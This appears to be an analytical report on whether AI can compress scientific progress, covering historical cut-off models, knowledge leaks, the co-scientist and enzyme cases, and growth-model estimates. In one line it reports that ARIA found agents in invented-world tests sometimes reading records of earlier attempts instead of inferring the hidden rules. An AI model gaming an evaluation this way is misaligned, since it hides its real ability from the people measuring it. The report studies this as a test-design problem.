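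Shortcuts might also exist because researchers in one field don't read the papers of another. The information scientist Don Swanson found the classic case in 1986. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up, described patients with unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found no paper suggesting that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, so he proposed the idea.

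Doctors soon tested the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

Swanson's prediction was good, but he didn't skip an intermediate result. Both halves of his argument were already in print, and he shortened the wait by connecting them, though perhaps not by much. The doctors justified their trial by the known effects of fish oil on blood vessels, so they might have had the idea without him.

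The main argument against shortcuts is that later work needs the evidence, tools and concepts that intermediate results supply. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, is a good test. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that matter might be nothing but curvature in space. His idea resembles Einstein's theory, but he couldn't do much with it. In general relativity, an apple falls mainly because of curvature that involves time, and physicists didn't combine space and time into one geometry until 1908, after Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

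According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Einstein started from the constant speed of light, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and the equivalence principle, which implies that a person in free fall feels no gravity. In 1870 Clifford could have known about Maxwell's theory and the drift in Mercury's orbit, but not the other two.

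Researchers also use intermediate results to check whether they are on the right track. Suppose a discovery takes ten correct choices, each from ten options. If an experiment can confirm each choice before the next, researchers need at most 100 attempts. If they can check only the final result, they may need 10 billion. (Arthur and Polak's program had this problem when it lost an intermediate result on the way to an adder.) A system that guessed each choice correctly half the time would need only about 1,000 attempts on average, even if it checked only the final result. A computer can easily make 1,000 attempts, but nobody could run 1,000 clinical trials to avoid ten smaller experiments. Shortcuts should therefore be more common where the final result is easy to check.

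### Choosing the cut-off date

To test whether AI can skip intermediate results, researchers can give a system only what people knew at some past date and ask it for a later result. In the best-known proposal, quoted in the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive something like general relativity. He says he would call a system that passed this test AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of thinking).

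It would be astonishing if a system with a 1911 knowledge cut-off derived general relativity, but it would mostly show that AI can complete a step faster. By 1911 Einstein already had the equivalence principle, the geometry of space and time had been worked out three years earlier, and mathematicians knew how to handle curvature. About four years of work remained, some of which Einstein spent on a 1913 version of the theory that he later abandoned. To test whether AI can skip an important intermediate result, such as special relativity, the cut-off has to come before that result. Somebody would also have to read the system's reasoning to check that it didn't work out special relativity along the way.

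*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which AI systems try to rediscover known breakthroughs. In a test like this, the system could ask for measurements, and people would supply only those that scientists could have made at the time. The experimenters should choose the target and the marking scheme in advance. They should also count wrong answers, because a system that offers 1,000 theories may include the right one by luck.

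The question can also give away part of the answer. In 1900 physicists had many unexplained measurements, most of which didn't lead to a revolution. A tester who asks about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, is telling the system which puzzle to take seriously.

### Checking for leaks

Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 would be much easier, but it doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone produced convincing text from the past. Up to 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914".

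Disguising a discovery can show how much a model relies on recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations and asked it to pick the one that really reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's earlier view. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, an experiment in 1887 had found no sign of the ether, the substance thought to carry light. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, whereas Einstein offered an alternative. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% with the names disguised, which is about what guessing would achieve.

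With the names disguised, the model still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula. Its accuracy on the other four cases was only about 35%. But two of those four were invented, so the model can't have read about them, and it had still scored 83% on them with the names in place. Names must therefore help in some way other than by prompting the model to recall history, so the overall fall from 87% to 48% when they were disguised probably overstates the role of memory.

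The cleaner method is to train a new model only on old text, but later knowledge still gets in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, but the model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to periodicals that had started before 1913. The catalogue had given every later volume the date of the first issue.

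Researchers check for leaks partly by measuring how much an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log2(p)/n

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a description of the event, and n is the length of the description in bytes. If the cut-off held, surprise should rise for events after it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows that such a rise doesn't prove the cut-off held. Its model of classical Chinese, trained on texts up to 1840, showed higher surprise on accounts of later years, but so did models with no cut-off at 1840, including one whose training data contained the test text.

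Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models about specific events. The table uses their more lenient marking, which doesn't require the right year. The last column shows accuracy on an easy test of school science, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
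| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

(The recall figures are for versions trained to follow instructions, and the science scores are for the versions before that training.)

Talkie's score of 0.9% is only about nine events out of 1,025, but a low score can mean that a model has a poor memory. Talkie recalls about half of the events from before its cut-off, so its training text may cover roughly 2% of the later ones. A single leaked article on relativity could be enough to invalidate a discovery test.

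### Predicting discoveries from old abstracts

Leaks are less of a problem for simpler programs that learn only from a fixed set of dated abstracts. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used one to look for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. Their program read 3.3 million abstracts and gave each word a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. It then ranked materials by how close their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric":

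similarity = (u · v)/(|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists treated as vectors, and the similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. A material could rank highly even if no abstract had called it thermoelectric, because chemists had described it in terms they also used for known thermoelectrics.

For the historical test, the team trained separate versions, each on abstracts up to a different past year. From each version's ranking, they took the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, chemists were eight times as likely to study one of these within five years as they were to study a random material from the same abstracts.

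The test is well designed and has a clean cut-off, but it measures which materials chemists later studied. It doesn't show whether those materials worked well or whether the prediction skipped a result that chemists needed. A program that was good at predicting fashions in chemistry would also have scored well.

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showed in 2023 that predicting scientists' behaviour helps predict discoveries. They built a network of papers, authors, materials and properties, and simulated walks through it. If many walks led from a property to a material through the same authors, someone was likely to connect the two soon. Adding authors improved predictions of discoveries by up to 400% over models that used only the papers' content.

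Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to search for "alien" hypotheses, which looked scientifically promising but which no group of researchers was well placed to think of. They judged these hypotheses largely by theoretical calculations, because the program picks ideas far from what people are likely to study next, and later discoveries therefore can't confirm them quickly. The method could bring some discoveries much sooner. But scientists could usually have tested a neglected combination of a known material and a known property already, so finding one doesn't require skipping an intermediate result.

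### Language models that stop at a date

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 in a project called Machina Mirabilis, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), he gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of the period without connecting the physics.

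Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because Isaac Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and the idea was in print long before 1900. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of Hla's model "includes some post-1900 data", though he also built a stricter one. The model he built his physics models on was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. By then, J. J. Thomson had suggested that light might be concentrated in separate spots.

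For general relativity, Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. This is the equivalence principle, which Einstein reached in 1907. So even a correct answer would have started from one of the main intermediate results.

The failures also don't show much about what AI can do in principle. Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and scored only 36.7% on the school science test, so it was unlikely to find general relativity.

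In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether their 1930 model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter and photocopying, or at the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They report no results from such a test. They found that the model could write very simple computer programs after seeing examples, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. In one case, given a program that shifts each letter in a message five places forward, it reversed the process by changing a plus to a minus. A stronger model would need more text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind current systems.

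Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks larger language models wouldn't solve the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a modern model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from. If he is right, AI would speed up the steps that follow a new concept, but the concept would still be needed. However, he argues from one historical case and doesn't report a date-limited test.

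Two experiments fit his view but don't prove it. 张 describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. *InquiTree* (2026) found that AI research agents did worse on problems from papers published after their training data ended. The agents may rely on memory, or the newer problems may have been harder.

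### Invented worlds

Researchers can avoid historical leaks and still use the strongest models by inventing the science. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to historical cut-offs. The British research agency ARIA has built tests in which agents investigate a hidden simulator. Invented worlds can still leak information, however. ARIA (2026) found that when old records were visible, agents sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

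For one of its tests, ARIA reports the best of three runs in each world, which raises the score. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs would succeed in at least one of three about 66% of the time. Taking the best run would be reasonable if a scientist could easily recognise the right answer, but less reasonable if checking each answer took a year.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This lets them test modern models, but the relativity example shows that a model may recognise a discovery from its structure even without those terms.

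Invented worlds would also allow a direct test of whether AI can skip intermediate results. Researchers could build a world where knowing one law helps agents find another, tell half of the agents the first law, and give the other half only the raw observations. If both groups found the second law equally often, and the second group's notes contained no version of the first law, the first law wasn't a prerequisite. The main weakness is that designers choose laws that somebody can find, and some laws of nature may not be findable.

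### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a problem about pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces make virus-like shells to travel in, but they can't make the tails that inject DNA into a new cell. After about ten years of work, the team had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, which explains how the same DNA gets into many species. They hadn't published this, but the co-scientist ranked it as its top hypothesis within two days.

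In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that his team deliberately set the system a question they had already answered. The comparison between ten years and two days is misleading, because the team spent much of the ten years producing what the system needed:

| Part of the work | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Finding that the same DNA occurs in different species | Earlier research |
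| Choosing this as the question to ask | Penadés's team |
| Showing that the DNA uses tails from viruses (published in 2023) | Penadés's team |
| Proposing that the shells take tails from a wider range of viruses | The co-scientist |
| Confirming it in the laboratory | Penadés's team |

The system's input included the 2023 paper. Penadés said afterwards that everything the system needed was already in print, though in separate pieces. The co-scientist therefore sped up one step, much as Swanson did with fish oil.

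That may still have been a useful step. In 2023 the team believed that the DNA could use tails only from a virus infecting the same cell, which may have kept them from seeing the answer. The system may have succeeded partly because it ignored this restriction. The researchers told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years. But their 2023 paper didn't exist at the start, so the relevant test is whether a system without access to it would have made the same proposal.

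Another of its suggestions is harder to explain by leaked knowledge. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *sparks of original thought*, Penadés says the system offered four other sensible hypotheses, including one that his team had never considered and was now investigating. If that hypothesis proves correct, it will be good evidence that the system can produce new ideas, though it could still be a combination of published results.

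Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that *Nature* had published its latest research on the system and that individual researchers could apply to use it, so other scientists can try it on their own unpublished findings. They can choose which papers to give it, but they can't control what the underlying model was trained on.

### Anthropic's enzyme

Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its Claude model made a discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement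 resembles CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what it does.

Much of the preparation was already complete. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude's claimed contribution was to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of a larger system. The search also relied on decades of DNA sequencing and on the example of CRISPR, which had led biologists to take such repeats seriously. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search. By that estimate, Claude greatly sped up a part of the work that many agents can easily share.

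A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that one of the group's scientists said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched their work. Anthropic rejects the suggestion that the discovery wasn't Claude's own.

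Both accounts could be partly true, since Claude might have found the pattern in the database whether or not it had encountered the group's work. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search several times with a model whose training ended before the group began using Claude. If that model picked out the same system about as often, the conversations probably made little difference.

A Stanford team had also independently described a similar but distinct system, according to a post by Amodei cited in Hindustan Times. When several groups reach similar results around the same time, they probably all had the prerequisites already. So even if Anthropic is entirely right, the agents took a step that others could also have taken, and did not skip one.

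### What a positive result would look like

Convincing evidence that an AI system can skip an intermediate result would require a test on a later result that scientists had reached only through the intermediate one. The system would have to reach the later result without finding the intermediate one in its training data, instructions or tools, and without deriving it along the way. An experiment would then have to confirm the system's answer, and the experimenters would have to report how many wrong answers it gave first.

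None of the tests described here meets these conditions. AI-produced proofs may provide cases in mathematics, where a new proof can avoid theory that every earlier proof used, but experimental science seems to have no clear example so far. The lack of examples is weak evidence that shortcuts are rare, because most of the tests used weak models or weren't designed to find shortcuts.

CRISPR would make a better test than relativity. Biologists could already cut DNA at a chosen place, but they had to design a new protein for each target. The first CRISPR tool that removed this need, published in 2012, used the enzyme Cas9, which depends on a helper molecule called tracrRNA that researchers had discovered in 2011. In 2015, researchers showed that a different enzyme, Cas12a, can cut chosen DNA without tracrRNA. Bacteria that make Cas12a were in genome databases before 2011, so a route that skipped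 tracrRNA already existed, but nobody took it.

Researchers could train a model on text up to the end of 2010, give it the DNA databases of that time and ask for a way to cut DNA at a chosen place without designing a new protein each time. If it picked out Cas12a and gave a workable recipe, it would have skipped an intermediate result that people reached first. There is far more text from before 2011 than from before 1911, so this model could be much more capable than any of the historical models.

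## Putting the estimate together: could a century of progress fit in a decade?

Suppose the critical path through a century of progress contains 40 years of thinking, 30 years of waiting and 30 years of physical work. Thinking means reading, calculating and designing. Waiting includes the years when nobody picked up a usable result and the months that proposals spent in a queue. Physical work includes growing cells, building instruments and following patients. The split is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for science as a whole. The total is less arbitrary, because any chain of discoveries from the start of a century to its end spans 100 years if it includes the waiting.

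If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the waiting ten times shorter and the physical work twice as fast (also illustrative figures), the path takes

40/100 + 30/10 + 30/2 = 0.4 + 3 + 15 = 18.4 years

That is a 5.4-fold speed-up, well short of the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. But at the same rate, 50 years of progress would take 9.2 years, which just meets the least demanding version of Amodei's prediction (50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years).

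Physical work accounts for 15 of the 18.4 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another five months, and eliminating all the waiting too would still leave 15 years. To reach ten years, the physical work has to fit into 6.6 years, which requires speeding it up about 4.5 times instead of the twofold speedup already included in the 15 years. Alternatively, bypasses like AlphaFold and surrogate models could remove 56% of the physical work, with the rest still sped up twofold.

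The answer depends heavily on how much of the original century was physical work. If waiting still accounts for 30 of those 100 years and thinking makes up the rest, the century fits in a decade only with less than about 13 years of physical work. With 60 years of physical work, it takes 33 years.

Suppose a second chain took only 80 years, with 20 of thinking, 20 of waiting and 40 of physical work. It used to have 20 years of slack, but after the same speed-ups it takes 0.2 + 2 + 20 = 22.2 years and becomes the critical path, so further improvements to the first chain would save no time. Once AI has eliminated most of the thinking and waiting time, the critical path will tend to be the chain with the most physical work, which may not be the one that used to take longest.

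### Mathematics, drugs and gravitational waves

Real projects vary widely in how their time splits between thinking and waiting. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, took about ten years of thinking and eight months of waiting for publication. In 1984 Gerhard Frey suggested a link between the theorem and a conjecture about certain curves. Ken Ribet proved the link in 1986, Andrew Wiles completed the proof of the theorem in September 1994, and a journal published it in May 1995.

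Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016 that an average drug project takes 31 months from making the molecule to the first test in humans, 81 months from there to the application for approval, and 16 months of review. LIGO's figures come from the earlier timeline, with construction, observation and rebuilding counted as physical work.

The table applies the same three speed-ups to each. It counts all the preclinical drug research and all of LIGO's prototypes as thinking, which errs toward overstating how much time AI could save.

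| Path | Thinking (years) | Waiting (years) | Physical work (years) | Total (years) | After speed-ups (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative century | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 10.7 | 0.17 | 63 |
| A typical drug | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| LIGO's first detection | 17 | 5 | 21 | 43 | 11.2 | 3.8 |

The figure of 63 assumes that AI thinks 100 times faster than Wiles, which is speculative. The agents that translated group theory into Lean worked about ten times as fast as people had, but on theorems that mathematicians had already proved. At ten times human speed, the Fermat path would take just over a year, a speed-up of 10. Duraisamy also gets 10, by guessing that AI could take over perhaps 90% of what slows mathematics down. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which limits the speed-up to 1.4.

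Physical work makes up about half of LIGO's path and nearly two-thirds of the drug's, compared with 30% in the illustrative century. If a century of medicine has the same split as a single drug's development, it would take about 33 years. The illustrative estimate is therefore probably too optimistic for experimental science and far too pessimistic for mathematics.

In some observational sciences, even doubling the pace of progress would be hard. NASA launched the Europa Clipper spacecraft in October 2024, and it should reach Jupiter in April 2030. If scientists need its results to design the next mission, two trips of that length take 11 years of travel alone. NASA considered a more powerful rocket that could have made the trip in under three years, so spending more money can save some of this time.

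### What the Covid vaccines show

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence that drug development can be much faster. The United States authorised Moderna's vaccine 342 days after the virus's genome was published.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing to inject a volunteer | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
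| Early human trials, until the final-stage trial began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Final-stage trial and review | 27 July–18 December | 144 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Most of the time saved compared with a normal vaccine came from overlapping the other steps, including the human trials, the second of which began before the first had finished. US regulators authorised the vaccine 18 days after Moderna applied, whereas review usually takes 16 months, though an emergency authorisation requires less follow-up than a full approval.

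Other steps were quick because scientists had done the work years before. Moderna could use the modified RNA of 2005 and a method for holding a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape, which researchers had published in 2017 for a related virus. It could also draw on long experience with the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells. Regulators had approved the first RNA drug delivered this way in 2018. Measured from 2005, the vaccine took more than 15 years, and the 342 days were about 6% of that time.

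The final trial shows that extra volunteers can shorten an experiment, but only to a certain minimum. Moderna needed enough infections among its 30,000 volunteers to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and a larger trial collects infections faster. But the two doses were 28 days apart, and regulators wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of follow-up after the second. Even with unlimited volunteers on the first day, the trial would have needed about 88 days before Moderna could apply, compared with the 126 it took.

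A century has room for about nine average drug projects in a row. At Moderna's pace, nine would take 8.4 years, so a century of drug development could fit in a decade with the methods of 2020, if every drug got the same priority and could draw on a similar stock of earlier research. Many diseases would rule this out. The trials behind the recent Alzheimer's antibodies followed patients for about 18 months, because the disease progresses slowly. Nine such trials in a row take 13.5 years, before anyone designs or reviews anything. (The trials may not all have to be in a row, since a company can often start on the next drug once it has early results from the last.)

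Amodei allows about a year for a drug that works really well. The Covid vaccines did, preventing about 95% of cases of a disease that was infecting huge numbers of people. Testing a drug with a small effect on a slow disease takes more patients and more time. A better designer can shorten that trial only by finding a drug with a larger effect or an earlier sign of whether it works.

### Common errors

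The illustrative century also shows how much some common mistakes change the answer.

| Error | Actual situation in the example | Speed-up with the error | Correct speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting papers as steps | Ten of the 30 years of physical work went into papers that later steps didn't need | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Using elapsed time as minimum time | The 30 years counted as extra physical work were waiting | 3.3 | 5.4 |
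| Confusing throughput with latency | Laboratories run twice as many experiments, but each takes as long as before | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Holding the graph fixed, so missing a bypass | AI removes half the physical work | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Holding the critical path fixed | The 80-year chain described above becomes critical | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Averaging the speed-ups | The times add up, so the slowest part dominates | 44 | 5.4 |

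The first two errors make the limit on speed-up look too low, and confusing throughput with latency makes it look too high. Counting papers can also make the limit look too high, because it inflates total work with papers that nobody needed, as in the Zabdeno network.

If AI makes 40% of the work 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole becomes only 1.7 times faster. The easiest mistake to make in conversation is to average the speedups, which gives a figure of at least 40.

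### A cross-check from growth economics

Economists estimate the effect of extra researchers without drawing a dependency graph. A common model is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment. A thousand times the effort gives a thousand times the progress if λ is 1, but about 32 times if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

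*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this model to argue that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. It sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so when research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4%/2.4). For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 21.5 (10^(1/0.75)). It must then grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is a factor of about 620, which the paper rounds to 600.

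The table repeats their calculation for other values of λ, adjusting β so that the model still gives 1.25% growth today.

| λ | Progress from a thousandfold increase in effort | Increase in effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 290 |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 620 |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 times | 290,000 |

Published estimates of λ cover much of this range. Charles Jones and John Williams found some evidence that it is above 0.5. Samuel Kortum's 1993 review of patent studies gave values from about 0.1 to 0.6. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools the results of many studies and notes that they vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite a 2024 argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent penalty arises because less able people join as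 research expands. Copies of an AI system wouldn't get less able as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them.

But even the increase in the bottom row of the table is well within what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches human research effort. So the exact value of λ matters less than whether λ stays constant over such a large increase in effort.

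There is a good reason to doubt it. A λ below 1 can mean that researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", or that they have to wait for one another's results. Copies of an AI system could avoid much of the duplication by sharing notes, but they would still have to wait for results that nobody has produced yet.

In the 100-result field from the start of the report, teams never duplicate each other's work, so only waiting for earlier results keeps λ below 1. By Brent's bound, one team needs 100 years and two need at most 60, which an economist would read as a λ of 0.74, almost exactly the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Going from ten teams to 100 lowers the bound from 28 years to 20.8, a λ of 0.13. Going from 100 to 1,000 gives a λ of 0.02. A researcher who measured λ when there were few teams could not tell from it how little adding teams would help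 later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider something like this in a footnote. They replace the power of S with the logarithm of S, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. They also drop the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is close enough to ten that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find. The logarithm is still a mild assumption, because it has no ceiling, whereas the speed-up in a dependency graph does.

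### What the positions disagree about

The sharpest disagreement is about whether thinking can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. Research effort then depends on

thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

By this formula, ten times as much thinking is always equivalent to five times as much research, even with no extra experiments. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 7,400 times as much thinking, which they round up to 10,000. In Duraisamy's calculation, by contrast, thinking cannot replace experiments, and infinitely fast thinking alone would speed up the illustrative path by a factor of 1.7.

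Each assumption fits some of the cases in earlier sections. AlphaFold and learned weather models fit the first, though both needed decades of data, while virtual cells so far fit the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best argument is that if thinking were almost unlimited, researchers would plan each experiment as carefully as if millions of years of work had gone into it, and would extract far more from existing data. That could reduce the number of experiments in a chain, but it wouldn't shorten an 18-month trial. A formula with fixed weights can't distinguish between needing fewer experiments and finishing each one faster.

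They are also estimating something different from the rest of this calculation. They argue that progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research even if medicine didn't advance at all. If half of progress came from fields that sped up 63 times and half from fields that sped up three times, the average would be 33. A century of progress would then take about three years, in which the slow fields would advance by nine years' worth.

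That is a legitimate way to define a century of progress, but it's less useful to a patient waiting for a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises quickly, so a simple average of growth rates overstates the total. The fields also depend on each other. Computational biology advances partly because laboratories measure new things, so a slow field can delay a fast one.

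Amodei can't use the averaging argument, because his prediction is about biology and medicine. He needs the physical work to shrink, and he expects this to happen gradually as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that human-like robots would speed up experiments at least tenfold. On the illustrative path, that would give 0.4 + 3 + 3 = 6.4 years, well inside a decade. But robots would mostly speed up sample handling and equipment building, and cells would still divide at the same rate.

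Blekhman disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse, as he does with Amodei, mainly about how much of a research project AI can affect. Even if AI systems could do all of a researcher's cognitive work, they would still have to wait for somebody to approve and fund an experiment.

Blekhman and Duraisamy are both sceptical, but they emphasise different causes of delay. Duraisamy stresses limits set by "the universe", such as the time needed to move material and build things. Blekhman puts more emphasis on institutions, which can change. Grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and he would like funders to decide in four weeks. That would be 13 to 20 times faster, so the illustrative tenfold cut in waiting is achievable for this kind of delay, with or without AI.

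His example of the start-up Capable suggests that some of the time attributed to physical work is really spent waiting. The company says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours, but only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. According to Blekhman, the speed came from running its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. If much of the 30 years of physical work consists of delays like these, a factor of 4.5 looks more plausible. But a day is too short to show how a drug affects an ageing mouse, and some disease models also take much longer than a day to produce a useful result.

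The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that more research output means more progress, which the other positions mostly take for granted. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they point out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making correspondingly faster progress. If the bottleneck is understanding or adopting new ideas, AI that produces more papers could make it worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth causes the queue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly.

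In terms of the calculation, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that waiting will fall by a factor of ten and think it could even rise. Duraisamy's formula, by contrast, can't give a speed-up below 1. Their view is closer to that of Blekhman, who also worries that AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge, though he expects substantial gains once institutions adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that more effort produces more technology. The evidence for a slowdown isn't strong, since progress is hard to measure and might have been slower still with fewer papers. But a slowdown is a risk that neither λ nor Amdahl's law captures.

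The last dispute is about how quickly AI itself will improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance that AI research by AI systems will set off a self-accelerating loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong that loop is now. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and multiply three quantities:

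return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capabilities

Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the product exceeds 1. They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate about 9%, which makes the product roughly 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate this way.

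This is a very rough estimate, and they think the figure is rising. The threshold would also be 19% rather than 15% if research effort has actually been quadrupling each year, because that implies a lower return to research. Shortages of human labour, data or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop further. A research note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that two of the paper's authors don't find the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

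Cunningham and colleagues study AI research, where the experiments run on computers, so their result doesn't contradict what Duraisamy, Blekhman or Narayanan and Kapoor say about laboratories and institutions. They allow for AI that becomes much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Their estimate also doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose conservative scenario has no self-accelerating loop. On the illustrative path, thinking a million times faster instead of 100 times faster would save less than five months. A stronger loop would bring a century of progress much closer to a decade only if the smarter systems it produced also found ways to do less physical work.
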